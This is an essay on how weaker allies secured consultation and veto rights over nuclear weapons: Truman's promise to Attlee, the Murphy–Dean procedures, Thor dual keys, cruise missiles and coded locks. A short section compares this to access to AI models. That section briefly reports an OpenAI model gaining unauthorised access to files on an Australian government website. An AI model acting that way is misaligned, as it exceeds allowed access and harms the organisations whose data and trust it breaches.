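# Shared control of dangerous technologies between unequal partners, and how the weaker partner can protect itself

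## The basic terms and a short history of joint control

States sometimes share control of a dangerous technology that only one of them can build. The other may supply land, money or crews, and usually wants a say over the technology's use in return. Britain was in this position in 1950. That summer, soon after the Korean War began, the United States Air Force sent bombers able to carry atomic weapons to bases in England, along with 30 bombs of the type that had destroyed Nagasaki. The bombs lacked only their fissile cores, which aircraft would have brought over if an attack had been ordered. *The American bomb in Britain* (Young, 2016) traces the base rights to an informal 1946 deal between the two countries' air force chiefs, who had worked together during the Second World War. The deal did not settle who would decide on an atomic strike from England.

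On 30 November 1950 President Truman told reporters that using the atomic bomb in Korea had always been under "active consideration". Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, flew to Washington the following week. According to the National Security Archive (2005), a research institute that publishes declassified records, Truman promised Attlee that he would consult London before using the bomb, unless the United States itself was attacked. Attlee asked for this in writing, but Truman refused, saying that a man's word "wasn't made any better by writing it down". The public statement after the talks committed him only to keeping the British government informed.

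Two months later Attlee told Parliament that the American units would stay as long as both governments thought this served their common defence, according to Hansard (1951), the official record of debates. Britain could therefore end their stay, but it had no written right to be asked before a particular attack. Harold Macmillan, a later prime minister, dated the bases to 1948 and the first understanding about their use to October 1951 (Hansard, 1957).

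### Control, custody and consent

Suppose a state called Norland builds a nuclear missile and stations it at an airfield in a smaller allied state, Sund. Norland could build and use the missile alone and Sund could not, so Norland is the stronger partner and Sund the weaker. The two have shared control if each has a recognised say over whether, when or how the missile is fired.

Custody means physical possession and guarding. If Norland's soldiers hold the keys to the bunker, Norland has custody, even though the bunker stands on Sund's land. Custody is separate from the right to decide, so guards can watch a warhead for years without any authority to order a launch. Official custody can also differ from actual possession. Betts (2025), in *Nervous Allies and Trump*, describes American weapons on allied airfields in the late 1950s that were officially in American custody but physically in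 the allies' possession.

Positive control is the power to use a technology, and negative control is the power to prevent its use. Norland has positive control if its own crew can launch the missile with its own codes. Sund has negative control if the missile cannot launch until a Sund officer opens a valve that nobody else can reach. Betts points out that a partnership cannot maximise one form of control without limiting the other, since a lock that blocks a wrong launch may also delay an intended one. Older documents use the terms differently. In a 1958 Anglo-American report, bombers under "positive control" flew to a set line and went no further without a definite order, which Betts would count as negative control.

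Two kinds of hardware enforce negative control. A two-key system, also called dual key, works only if an officer from each partner performs a separate action. A permissive action link is a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon unusable until someone supplies the code. The difference matters to Sund because a working second key lets it stop Norland, while a coded lock lets Norland stop Sund if only Norland has the code.

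Other safeguards exist only as promises. Consultation is a duty to ask or inform a partner before acting, and Norland can meet it with a telephone call and then fire against Sund's advice. A consent right goes further and forbids the launch unless Sund agrees, but it does not physically prevent one. If Norland's soldiers hold the warhead, the launcher and the codes, they can launch without Sund's consent in minutes, and Sund can only protest. Conversely, Sund might have no consent right and still be able to block a launch because its own pilots would have to carry the weapon.

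Real arrangements mix these elements. The United States keeps about 100 nuclear bombs in five NATO countries. Majnemer finds in *A Nuclear Veto?* that only the United States has positive control over them, because an ally can deliver a bomb only after Washington has authorised its use and released it. It is much less clear whether the host countries have negative control. Some would fly the bombs themselves and could order their pilots to stay on the ground, but American crews would deliver other bombs.

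### Four kinds of inequality

"Stronger" and "weaker" cover several differences between the partners. The most obvious is the ability to build the weapon. Norland can replace the missile, improve it or make more, while Sund has to take what it is offered. This gap can narrow, as it did when Britain developed its own atomic and then thermonuclear weapons in the 1950s. Young credits that success with prompting the United States to resume nuclear cooperation.

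Knowledge is a separate matter, and it covers plans as well as engineering. In the early Cold War, British officials knew little about American war plans. This weakened any claim to be consulted, since a government can hardly object to a target list it has never seen. Norland may also make a black-box transfer, in which it supplies a working missile, or only its output, but withholds how the missile is made. If Norland then promises that the missile cannot reach a certain neighbour, Norland becomes the prover, the party that must show it keeps a rule. Sund becomes the verifier, the party that checks, and it must do so without opening the casing.

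Possession does not always go with either of these. By the late 1950s Britain could build its own bombs, yet the Royal Air Force also relied on American ones, which American units continued to control. Betts recounts that in 1960 visiting members of Congress found West German pilots sitting in aircraft carrying American nuclear weapons, though West Germany had no bomb of its own. A partner that possesses a weapon may still be unable to use it because it lacks a code. A partner has operational independence if it can use a system without the supplier's permission at that moment, even if it needs the supplier for upkeep. Sund would have operational independence if it bought the missile outright and could fire it alone, even if it had to send the missile back to Norland for repairs every few years.

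The fourth inequality is in exposure to the consequences, which is often greater for the weaker partner. A missile at Sund's airfield gives Norland's enemy a reason to strike Sund first. British ministers acknowledged this risk in public. In an exchange recorded in Hansard, David Ormsby-Gore told Parliament that the atomic bases "would be one of the first targets in the event of war", but that the government meant to keep them because they deterred aggression. Young describes secret assessments from the period, which concluded that few people would survive such an attack and that Britain would become "untenable" as a base. In 1952, Winston Churchill welcomed American plans for airfields in North Africa because other countries would then be Soviet targets as well.

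So the state with the least power over a weapon may have the most to lose from its use. This gives it a strong reason to want a veto, but doesn't give it one. The host also has something the builder wants. While American bombers lacked the range to reach the Soviet Union from home, English airfields were valuable to the United States, even though Britain was weaker in other respects. The airfields became less valuable once long-range B-52 bombers and intercontinental missiles came into service.

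### Abandonment and entrapment

A weaker partner's demands depend on its fears. Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, analysed alliances through two fears, which he credited the political scientist Michael Mandelbaum with first setting out. Abandonment is being left undefended, and entrapment is being dragged into a conflict one did not choose. Sund has reason to fear both. If an enemy invaded, Norland might hold back its missile to spare its own cities. Norland might also quarrel with that enemy over distant territory and fire from Sund, drawing retaliation against Sund's population. In 1958, a State Department official attributed the same two fears to the British: the Americans might come too late, or might involve Britain in a war of their own making.

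Snyder observed that the fears of abandonment and entrapment normally "vary inversely", because the steps that reduce one tend to increase the other. If Sund fears abandonment, it can host more missiles, let Norland's crews fire at shorter notice and back Norland in its quarrels. Each step makes Norland more likely to act, including when Sund would much rather it did not. Snyder notes that firm support may make an ally more intransigent, and that a state has more bargaining power over its ally while its own commitment stays vague. If Sund fears entrapment instead, it can insist on a veto. This makes it safer from Norland's wars but gives the enemy reason to doubt that the missiles would ever be fired. Majnemer finds the same trade-off in NATO today, where a credible allied veto would weaken the bombs as a deterrent.

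This is only a tendency. Betts argues that if President Trump bullies both allies and adversaries, the fears of abandonment and entrapment can apply equally. These fears can also differ within a country. During the Cold War, European governments worried more about abandonment, while their publics worried more about entrapment. South Korea may now show the reverse. Betts cites surveys in which up to 76 per cent of the public favoured a national nuclear weapon, while two-thirds of elite respondents were opposed or unsure. Half of those who were opposed or unsure said they would change their minds if the United States abandoned South Korea.

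The stronger partner also depends on the weaker one. In Snyder's terms, the European members of NATO depended directly on the United States for their defence, while the United States depended on them indirectly, because it wanted to contain Soviet power. Similarly, Norland does not need Sund's army, but it would be worse off if an enemy took Sund.

### How an AI model differs from a bomb

The same questions now arise over artificial intelligence. A modern AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. During training, computers repeatedly adjust a large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model does its task well, for instance continuing a text. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Anyone who has a model's weights and enough computing power can run it.

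A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, apply the term to general-purpose systems such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. One danger is that such models could be used for computer attacks. In July 2026, British and American government institutes published a test in which models attempted a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The strongest closed models, whose developers don't release the weights, succeeded in six or seven of ten attempts, while Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten.

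Anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them, which is one large difference from a bomb. If Norland gives Sund a missile, Norland has one fewer, and Sund cannot make more without a factory. If Norland gives Sund a model's weights, Norland keeps its own set, and Sund can make as many copies as it has room to store or pass them to a third country. Norland could never be sure of getting them all back. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight models. The Straits Times' *AI has granted America vast new powers*, an article from *The Economist*, draws a comparison with cryptography, whose export the United States blocked in the 1970s and whose methods became public anyway. But a copy is of little use without machines to run it on, and these are scarce. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that about 90 per cent of the relevant computing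 power is in the United States and China.

The other difference is how people reach a model. Most users of the leading American models never hold the weights. They send requests over a network to computers that the supplier runs or rents. The supplier therefore keeps custody of the model and can refuse any individual request, wherever the user is. Norland would need transport aircraft and probably Sund's cooperation to take back its missile, and Sund could block the runway, but Norland can withdraw a model just by changing the settings on its own systems, which Sund has no physical way to prevent. In June 2026, an American order led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide, including for users in allied countries.

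An AI model can do damage in a country that has never hosted it, unlike a missile in Sund, which exposes Sund to danger because it is based there. In September 2026 the Australian prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

### Arrangements from 1943 to 2026

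- **1943:** Roosevelt and Churchill sign the Quebec Agreement, which requires each country's consent before the other uses the atomic bomb.
- **1946:** The US Congress passes the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts nuclear sharing; the air force chiefs make their informal deal on English bases.
- **1948:** A new understanding between the United States, Britain and Canada cancels the Quebec rule on consent.
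- **1950:** Truman gives Attlee a spoken promise of consultation.
- **1951:** Churchill tells Parliament that emergency use of the bases is a matter for "joint decision", in the wording that Hansard (1951) preserves.
- **1958:** Britain accepts American Thor missiles under a two-key system, and the Murphy–Dean agreement sets out how the two governments would decide on a nuclear attack.
- **1958:** The US–UK Mutual Defence Agreement reopens the exchange of nuclear weapons information.
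- **1962:** NATO adopts the Athens Guidelines on consultation, Italy obtains a joint authorisation agreement, and the United States agrees at Nassau to supply Britain with Polaris missiles.
- **1963:** Canada and the United States sign an agreement on nuclear warheads for Canadian forces.
- **1964:** A group of states founds Intelsat, a jointly owned satellite system.
- **1968:** West Germany obtains a limited consultation agreement.
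- **1983:** American cruise missiles arrive in Britain without a British second key.
- **2007:** Britain and Norway begin joint research on how to verify the dismantling of a nuclear warhead.
- **2022:** A NATO factsheet makes a nuclear mission conditional on approval by the alliance's Nuclear Planning Group and authorisation by the American president and British prime minister.
- **June 2026:** The United States restricts foreign access to two Anthropic models.
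- **September 2026:** Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 without giving Britain's AI Security Institute a chance to test it first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.
- **September 2026:** Washington asks OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities have reviewed them, as Business Standard reports.
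- **October 2026:** Washington reverses that request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

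## The right to be consulted before use

Britain at first had a veto over American use of the bomb, a stronger right than consultation. In the *Quebec Agreement* of August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill pooled their countries' atomic research and promised that neither would use the bomb against a third party "without each other's consent". The clause bound both countries equally, although the Americans were building the large plants and paying most of the cost. It applied in the summer of 1945, when American officials told their British counterparts of the decision to bomb Japan and the British raised no objection. According to *No Annihilation Without Representation*, a history of how NATO would have decided on nuclear use, it is debatable whether an objection would have made any difference. In January 1948 a new understanding cancelled the clause and left Britain with no agreed say over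 the bomb.

### The promise to Attlee

Truman's spoken promise to Attlee in December 1950 went further than his advisers had intended. Their paper for the talks recommended stressing the American wish to "move in step with the British" while making no commitment that restricted American action. In *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)*, two State Department officials, Jessup and Arneson, recorded how the promise was then weakened. The day after giving it, Truman left the meeting with Attlee and went to his office with five officials. One of them, Robert Lovett, recalled how much the Quebec clause had disturbed leading members of Congress. Arneson then drafted the weaker wording of the public statement, which did not mention consultation.

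The British minutes recorded the promise. When officials compared records, the Americans asked the British to delete it, arguing that the president had since corrected himself. The British removed it from the copy they sent to Washington but kept it in their own files. A single copy of Jessup's note of the promise also survived, outside the official American account. Both governments knew what Truman had said but disagreed about whether it counted.

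British ministers spent the following year seeking a firmer commitment to consultation. In September 1951 the foreign secretary, Herbert Morrison, told the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, that it would be very bad if Britain learned of an attack from its bases only after a bomb had dropped. The State Department's *US-UK Consultation on Atomic Warfare* (1951) records that Acheson saw no difficulty about prior consultation on the use of bases in Britain, but considered American action from elsewhere a separate question.

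Later that week a British air marshal, Sir William Elliot, asked directly whether the Americans would consult before acting. *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Director of the Policy Planning Staff (Nitze)* records the answer from Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, that the United States could make no commitment, even to consult. He would agree to regular talks if the British accepted that these limited nobody's sovereignty, bound nobody, and rested only on a present intention to talk. The British ambassador, Sir Oliver Franks, objected that stating an intention is in a sense a commitment, but Nitze disagreed. On the bases, however, another American official at the meeting went further and said the United States would obviously need Britain's agreement.

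### Joint decision and the 1958 procedures

The public wording of January 1952 reflected this division. Truman and Churchill stated that the use of the bases in an emergency would be "a matter for joint decision", but only "in the light of the circumstances prevailing at the time". Nobody defined those circumstances, and the National Security Archive calls the phrase an escape clause. The wording was stronger than the 1950 promise because a joint decision requires Britain's consent, but weaker because it covered only bases in Britain and not the bomb itself. An American aircraft flying from another country needed no British agreement.

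The spoken promise lapsed when Truman left office. In March 1953 Anthony Eden, by then foreign secretary, asked the new administration to renew both undertakings. The State Department's *Use of United Kingdom Bases and Consultation with the United Kingdom* (1953) shows that he got the sentence about bases almost at once. Eden said Britain wanted neither publicity for the private promise nor a veto, but Eisenhower still refused to repeat it. He gave Eden a weaker assurance that in an emergency the United States would take "every possible step" to consult Britain and other allies.

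Neither text explained how two leaders would reach a decision with Soviet bombers on the way. Harold Macmillan raised this with Eisenhower in April 1958, at a time when Parliament was pressing his government for an agreement on consultation, as Jones (2024), in *A matter of joint decision*, describes. By 7 June an American diplomat and the chairman of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee had agreed a set of procedures. Murphy and Dean (1958), in *Report to the President and the Prime Minister*, specified that the president and the prime minister would take the joint decision by speaking personally with each other. They planned for two situations:

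- **Strategic warning** meant intelligence that an enemy might be about to start a war, early enough to deploy forces and bring them to full readiness. The two governments would share the intelligence, and their leaders would then consult.
- **Tactical warning** meant positive evidence, such as a radar signal, that an attack was imminent or under way. The American bomber commander could then send his alert aircraft towards their targets at once, but the leaders would have to talk before the aircraft reached the line beyond which they needed definite orders.

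The procedures covered American strategic bombers in Britain, the Thor missiles due to arrive there, and British bombers carrying American weapons. They did not cover American forces anywhere else. The United States also kept the right to withdraw its aircraft from Britain, so it could have moved the bombers elsewhere after a British refusal if there was enough time.

From Kennedy onwards, new presidents and prime ministers routinely renewed the understanding, usually after a British letter. They also extended it to new weapons. Burr (2021), in *Concern About Future U.S. Reliability Influenced British Quest for Trident Missiles*, reports that a 1983 update added cruise missiles. When Britain agreed in 1960 to provide a Scottish base for American missile submarines, Macmillan wanted a joint decision on any launch within 100 miles of British territory. Eisenhower conceded a right of consent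 only within territorial waters, and the Pentagon's objections kept even that from being published. Britain also wanted freedom of action for itself, and in 1961 it obtained an amendment that excluded its own bombers when they carried British weapons.

### What other allies obtained

The US Air Force began deploying nuclear weapons at Goose Bay, a base it leased in eastern Canada, in the summer of 1950, before Canada had any promise about them. The State Department told Canadian diplomats only after Attlee's visit to Washington that the same loose understanding applied to them. The ambiguity between "inform" and "consult" then became contentious for Canada too, according to University of Toronto Libraries' *13 December 1950*. In 1952 Canada also received the "joint decision" wording.

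Canadian officials were more willing than the British to specify when the Americans could act without consulting them. They would have let the Americans act without even notifying them if the Soviet Union attacked North America or another NATO member, but had strong reservations about extending this to an attack on American forces anywhere in the world. In 1965 the two countries settled terms for nuclear air-defence weapons. Their leaders would consult before declaring the highest state of alert, which released the weapons, but the commander of their joint air defences could use them without that step in "emergency circumstances". Unusually, Canada also obtained the wording of President Johnson's secret advance authorisation to the commander.

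The other members of NATO were promised consultation at Athens in May 1962, when the United States had about 5,000 nuclear weapons in Europe. Under the Athens Guidelines, the allies could expect to be consulted if the Soviet Union attacked with conventional forces or with nuclear weapons on a small scale, but not after an "unmistakable" nuclear attack. The United States and Britain also declared that they would consult the alliance about nuclear use anywhere in the world, "if time permits". The public communiqué, which NATO reprinted in *Nuclear Planning Group*, announced an exchange of information about nuclear weapons but did not mention this undertaking. In late 1968 Canada and the European members proposed a more precise mechanism for consultation. The American ambassador to NATO replied that "consultation is Presidential business" and that the nuclear powers would make the final decision.

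West Germany had more at stake than most. In 1964 the American defence secretary put the combined power of the nuclear weapons on its soil at more than 5,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. In November 1967 the West German government asked for a right of consent over any "selective" (limited) use of those weapons. In September 1968 it obtained only a right to be consulted about such use, along with a hot line to Washington. It had no say over the weapons' general release in an all-out war.

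The Americans kept these terms secret from other allies. Britain and West Germany did not know of each other's arrangements until 1969, when the West German defence minister, Helmut Schmidt, told his British counterpart about the German one. American officials were dismayed, and the West Germans agreed to let very few people know. The Dutch knew even less. In 1965 the United States planned to store nuclear depth charges at a British air base for the Dutch navy's anti-submarine aircraft. Johnson and the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, agreed that their two countries would decide jointly whether to release them to the Dutch. Senior State Department officials recommended telling the Dutch something about the conditions of storage, but nothing about the underlying arrangement between president and prime minister. The Dutch government therefore did not know that its crews would have to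 wait for the two leaders to confer before receiving the weapons.

### Whether consultation protects the weaker partner

Consultation protects a weaker partner if the stronger partner asks in time, the weaker partner knows enough to answer, and its answer influences the decision.

Even the written understandings left it uncertain whether the United States would consult its allies before using the bomb. In June 1952, five months after the "joint decision" communiqué, the National Security Council's *Staff Study* (1952) set out how a president should take advice on that decision. The process would normally start with a recommendation from the military chiefs. The president would then meet his advisers, and they would settle the extent and timing of any consultation with other governments. The study noted that some governments had to consent before the United States could use their bases, but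 it left consultation with all others to be settled during the crisis. The Cuban missile crisis, five months after Athens, gave allies little reason to expect consultation. Washington did not consult NATO about how to handle the crisis, even though it could have ended in nuclear war.

The time available for consultation depended on who struck first. The British Embassy's *Aide Memoire* (1958), written for the talks between Murphy and Dean, estimated that radar might give as little as forty minutes to decide on retaliation. In that time ministers had to assemble and the prime minister had to reach the president. British officials expected even less time once missiles replaced bombers as the main threat. But they thought there would be time for normal consultation if the West decided to use strategic nuclear weapons first, in reply to a conventional attack. An ally afraid of entrapment most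 needs to be consulted in that case. Churchill had told Truman in January 1952 that consultation was necessary if the Americans took the initiative from British bases. Eisenhower wanted a free hand there as well, which lack of time cannot fully explain. A White House (1954) memorandum records his view that if American forces were to stay in Europe, the United States must be free to initiate nuclear use when they were threatened.

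Britain's information was poor at first. Churchill received a briefing on American war plans in January 1952, but British efforts to learn more over the next few weeks failed, according to Jones (2011), in *Great Britain, the United States, and Consultation*. That June Churchill heard a rumour that the Americans might use nuclear weapons against dams on the Yalu River, between Korea and China, and had to write to Truman to ask. There was no such plan, but Churchill had no way of knowing. By 1958 the United States, Britain and Canada had agreed to exchange intelligence about Soviet intentions, but this did not cover everything the Americans were doing. In July 1965 Canadian officials learned that the US Air Force had moved nuclear weapons for its fighters to Goose Bay, after Washington had said it had no immediate plans to do so.

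Britain could claim a formal right to refuse only the use of its own bases and waters, but its political influence went further. Acheson told Morrison it was inconceivable that the United States would enter a war without knowing whether it had allies. Eisenhower said the United States could not wholly disregard British views if the British were to fight alongside it, except after a surprise attack like Pearl Harbor. Jones concludes that British views could restrain Washington because the United States needed allied support. Since this influence came from what Britain could contribute to a war, an ally with the same written promise but less to contribute would have had less influence.

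### The American case for a free hand

American officials had serious reasons for refusing firmer terms. A surprise attack could destroy bombers on the ground, so minutes spent on a telephone call might leave the West unable to retaliate. The allies accepted this, and Franks himself gave the bombing of Chicago or London as an example of when no one would consult first.

A second argument concerned deterrence. If the Soviet leaders believed that any one of 15 NATO governments could block a nuclear response, they might doubt that it would ever come. To avoid this problem, the strategist Klaus Knorr proposed in 1963 that five member states should decide by majority vote in wartime. Oddly, three states without nuclear weapons could then have outvoted the United States and Britain and authorised the use of those two countries' weapons.

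The legal argument against promising consultation rested on the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which let the president direct the delivery of atomic weapons to the armed forces. Truman's officials held that by law only he could authorise their use, and Canada's senior foreign affairs official understood the Act to rule out any commitment to consult another government. That reading seems too broad. The Act was a better argument against giving another government a veto than against consulting it, because a president who alone may decide can still promise to ask someone first. Truman made such a promise, and Eisenhower formally agreed to procedures for consultation in 1958.

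Finally, Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, worried in 1953 that other allies would hear of a promise to Britain and try to secure a veto. Dulles saw no point in "whetting the appetite" of the rest of NATO. Others did ask, but West Germany asked for a right of consent without knowing what Britain had, so secrecy did not prevent the demand. The United States also granted consultation to several allies without giving any of them a general veto. Not every ally wanted a say. In the mid-1950s, members of the Danish government feared that if the public knew Denmark could influence a nuclear decision, they would face strong pressure to oppose one.

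### Influence before a crisis

Most of these objections concern the last hour before a launch, but consultation can begin years earlier. In 1951 Franks asked for talks about crises as they arose, places where one might arise, and general principles. A prime minister who had to call the president in an emergency would then already know how the Americans were thinking. Even Nitze, who would promise nothing, found such talks useful. They had revealed a serious disagreement about how to respond to a Soviet attack on Japan, and shown that neither government would rule out atomic weapons if Yugoslavia were attacked.

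Early talks also gave the British a chance to argue with American plans. In December 1953 Eisenhower told Churchill that if the communists deliberately broke the armistice in Korea, the Americans expected to use atomic weapons against military targets but not cities. Dulles noted in *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of State* that Churchill and Eden preferred, where the situation allowed, to delay any atomic response until public opinion had time to develop.

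In at least one case Britain changed the plans themselves, which gave it a safeguard that did not depend on a telephone call from Washington. NATO's supreme commander, an American general, wanted to be sure of controlling the tactical bombers assigned to him in a war. The British feared that he might use nuclear weapons without authority. In 1959 the two governments agreed that the head of the Royal Air Force, not the NATO commander, would order British tactical bombers to immediate readiness on tactical warning.

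NATO made this kind of consultation permanent through the Nuclear Planning Group, which first met in April 1967 with ministers and representatives from seven countries. The alliance created the group after shifting from debates about shared ownership and control towards consultation on policy. By January 1969 defence ministers had spent three years discussing tactical nuclear weapons in the group and its predecessor, according to the State Department's *The State of European Thinking about the NATO Tactical Nuclear Weapons Issue* (1969). Jens Stoltenberg, a later NATO secretary general, credited the group with an "indispensable role" in reducing NATO's nuclear arms. The alliance went from eleven nuclear systems in Europe in 1971 to one by 2017, though the end of the Cold War must account for much of that reduction. The group dealt only with peacetime planning, and NATO deliberately left the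 wartime decision vague because its members did not want to expose their divisions.

More recent arrangements also let the weaker partner take part in planning but not in the decision. The United States and South Korea created a Nuclear Consultative Group through the Washington Declaration of April 2023. In the declaration, the United States promised to "make every effort to consult" South Korea about any nuclear use on the Korean Peninsula. Eisenhower had told Eden something similar seventy years earlier. South Korean officials gained a regular forum for discussing nuclear planning, but the American president kept sole authority over use.

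When President Macron opened a debate in March 2025 on using French nuclear weapons to protect other European countries, he also said that the decision to use them would always remain with the French president. In the Northwood Declaration that July, France and Britain stated that they could coordinate their nuclear forces, though each would remain independent. Britain can therefore still decide whether to use its own weapons, while a European partner without nuclear weapons could only try to influence the French president.

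## The power to stop use

Between 1959 and 1963, Britain could physically prevent the launch of some of the American nuclear weapons on its soil. The Royal Air Force (RAF) operated 60 American Thor missiles from 20 sites in England, and its crews could launch one only if a British officer turned a key. Each missile had a range of 1,500 miles and carried a warhead about a hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

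The second key was a response to a political problem. Macmillan and Eisenhower had agreed on the missiles in principle in March 1957, but the Labour opposition was attacking the government for knowing too little about American nuclear operations in Britain and having too little control over them. According to *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000), the British asked for a paragraph that "would at least appear to give the UK some physical control" over missiles on American bases. The draft agreement of January 1958 went beyond appearances by including a two-key procedure.

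### Two keys on the Thor missiles

Britain owned the missiles, and RAF crews operated them. The United States owned the warheads, and American officers had custody of them, as American law required. In Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom*, a history of the missiles, Macmillan is quoted as telling Parliament that only British personnel could fire the rockets, while the Americans would have "negative control" through the warhead. A launch would have gone as follows:

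1. The prime minister sends a coded order through RAF Bomber Command to the British launch control officer. The president sends a separate coded order through the US Air Force to an American authentication officer at the same site.
2. The RAF crew checks the equipment and the target, then starts the countdown.
3. The crew rolls back the missile's shelter, raises the missile upright and enters the targeting data.
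4. The crew loads the fuel and checks the target again.
5. The missile switches to its own power supply.
6. Once both officers have authenticated their orders, they turn their keys. The British key starts the launch and the American key arms the warhead.

The launch sequence took about 15 minutes. The crew could pause it eight minutes before launch, when the missile was upright but not yet fuelled, or two minutes before, when it was fuelled. A fuelled missile could wait only two hours before the liquid oxygen froze some of its parts, and it then needed six hours to recover. The two leaders could therefore have conferred during a pause, but not for long.

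Custody of the warheads was harder to settle. The original plan was to keep them in central stores, apart from the missiles. Crews would have needed 57 hours to ready a missile if its warhead was at Lakenheath, an air base in Suffolk, and 24 hours if it was at one of the four main Thor bases. British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, so in May 1960 the warheads went onto the missiles permanently. That month Christian Herter, the American secretary of state, received a letter whose writer questioned whether the warheads were still in American custody. The writer argued that if the only real control was one of two firing keys, the ally with the other key could claim exclusive custody too.

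### Getting round the other key

In 1960 an RAF officer accidentally armed a Thor missile by leaning on the American keyway. The manufacturer and the US Air Force immediately began correcting the fault in all the missiles. Another launch officer recalled that finding ways around the dual-key system was "a game we all played", apparently to expose its weaknesses. The American officer normally kept his key in a safe at the site, and the Americans never fitted Thor with coded locks. Twigge and Scott think that British crews might have been able to arm their missiles in a crisis.

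An American attempt to launch without Britain would have been far harder. Only one American took part in the launch procedure, while RAF personnel did everything needed to raise, fuel and fire the missile. Twigge and Scott find it virtually inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden the British veto. On this one system, the weaker partner had the more secure power to stop a launch, because its own people operated the missile.

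The keys controlled only the launch. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the head of Bomber Command, Air Marshal Sir Kenneth Cross, brought 59 of the 60 Thors to 15 minutes' readiness, apparently without consulting the Americans. The US Air Force's headquarters in Britain must have known, but the available records give no sign that senior officials in Washington did. Washington was treating the readiness of Soviet missiles in Cuba as a sign that Moscow meant to fire them. Moscow could have interpreted the British alert the same way, and Washington could not have used the American key to prevent the alert.

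### Cruise missiles without a second key

Britain retired the Thors in 1963. In December 1979 NATO responded to new Soviet SS-20 missiles aimed at Western Europe by deciding to place 464 American cruise missiles in five European countries. Britain agreed to take 160, which the United States would own and operate. Their use fell under the "joint decision" formula of 1952. When a Labour MP asked whether this meant dual-key control, the minister answered "No", according to Hansard (1980).

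The critics included people who accepted that the missiles might be necessary. William Rodgers, a former Labour defence minister who had joined the new Social Democratic Party, opened a debate on them in February 1983. He pointed out that the Thor agreement had required a joint decision to launch, while the 1952 formula covered only the use of bases. This mattered because cruise missiles would leave their bases by road before firing. Rodgers asked the armed forces minister, Peter Blaker, whether "use of bases" included the launch, but Hansard (1983) shows that Blaker declined to go into detail. In the same debate, the Liberal MP David Penhaligon said he wanted the prime minister to have a "physical 'No'" in case a maverick president fired the missiles whatever the British government did.

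Lord Kennet had already told the House of Lords why an arrangement that suited bombers might not suit missiles (Hansard, 1980). A host can order foreign aircraft to leave within minutes, he said, but removing cruise missiles would mean driving heavy vehicles to a port and finding a ship. That could take days, so Britain could not quickly send the missiles away if relations broke down in a crisis.

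Ministers replied that a second key was available but too expensive. The United States had offered one to any host that bought the missiles and supplied the crews. In Hansard's *cruise missiles*, the defence secretary, Michael Heseltine, put the cost at about £1 billion over ten years, and Blaker said it would take well over 1,000 extra servicemen. Rodgers doubted that Britain would have to buy the missiles. Blaker admitted that the government had not discussed the matter with Washington again, because it was satisfied with the existing terms. A Labour MP recalled in Hansard (1983) that Heseltine was also reported to have argued that the Americans might demand a key over Polaris, Britain's submarine missiles.

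Lord Gladwyn asked in Parliament why, if Britain already had a veto, Washington would not confirm it with a key unless Britain bought the weapons "at prohibitive expense" (Hansard, 1983). The minister replied that the arrangements needed no confirmation.

The government did close the gap in the wording. It updated the Murphy–Dean procedures to cover the launch itself, which Burr describes as an attempt to placate the MPs who wanted a dual key. In May 1983 Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, told Parliament that nobody would fire a nuclear weapon from British territory, on or off the bases, without the prime minister's agreement (Hansard, 1983). In a letter about the missiles that December, Thatcher (1983) cited President Reagan as saying that the arrangements were "tantamount to a veto".

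Britain now had an explicit right of consent, but still no physical means of enforcing it at the launcher. A retired American admiral, Gene La Rocque, said on British television that nobody in Europe could stop the United States from firing its weapons from Britain. Heseltine called this untrue, but he was relying on the agreement, while La Rocque was talking about physical power. One Conservative MP argued that Britain controlled the gas, water, electricity and traffic on which the American bases depended. A Labour member said it was pathetic to suggest stopping a missile by cutting off the water. Blaker made the better point that RAF personnel would make up a substantial part of the force guarding the missiles, on and off the bases.

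Even so, those guards would have had to obstruct armed American allies, within minutes, on a clear order from London. A British officer at a Thor site could have blocked a launch by doing nothing. The main practical advantage of a second key is that it works even if the government is undecided, cut off or afraid of a confrontation.

### Coded locks and who holds the code

Rodgers also told Parliament that Thor's two keys were based on a permissive action link. Twigge and Scott contradict him, and dual keys and permissive action links serve different purposes. The computer scientist Bellovin says in a presentation on permissive action links (2004) that the original motive for them was to prevent America's own allies from using the weapons.

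President Kennedy ordered the locks in June 1962 for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would use them. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains his order and a memorandum by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. In the main design, an electromechanical lock kept the weapon inoperable until the lock received a preset number. For bombs that could not easily be fitted with this lock, Wiesner described a temporary measure in which a mechanical combination lock covered the socket for an arming plug, and the plug was kept in a safe that could destroy its contents.

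Wiesner listed four possible aims for such devices:

- to stop a mentally disturbed individual from firing a weapon;
- to meet the legal and political requirements of American control;
- to prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in combat;
- to make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it.

He thought the available locks would work well against a disturbed individual and would deter unauthorised use by troops. They could not fully protect a seized weapon, because that would require a device that destroyed the weapon if someone tried to bypass the lock.

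None of these aims involved giving the host a veto. Wiesner wrote that the code could be held at any level of command, and if necessary by the American custodian in the field. If the president decided to use a bomb despite the host's objections, his subordinates could send the code to that custodian, and the host would have no code to withhold. The lock therefore strengthens only the owner's negative control.

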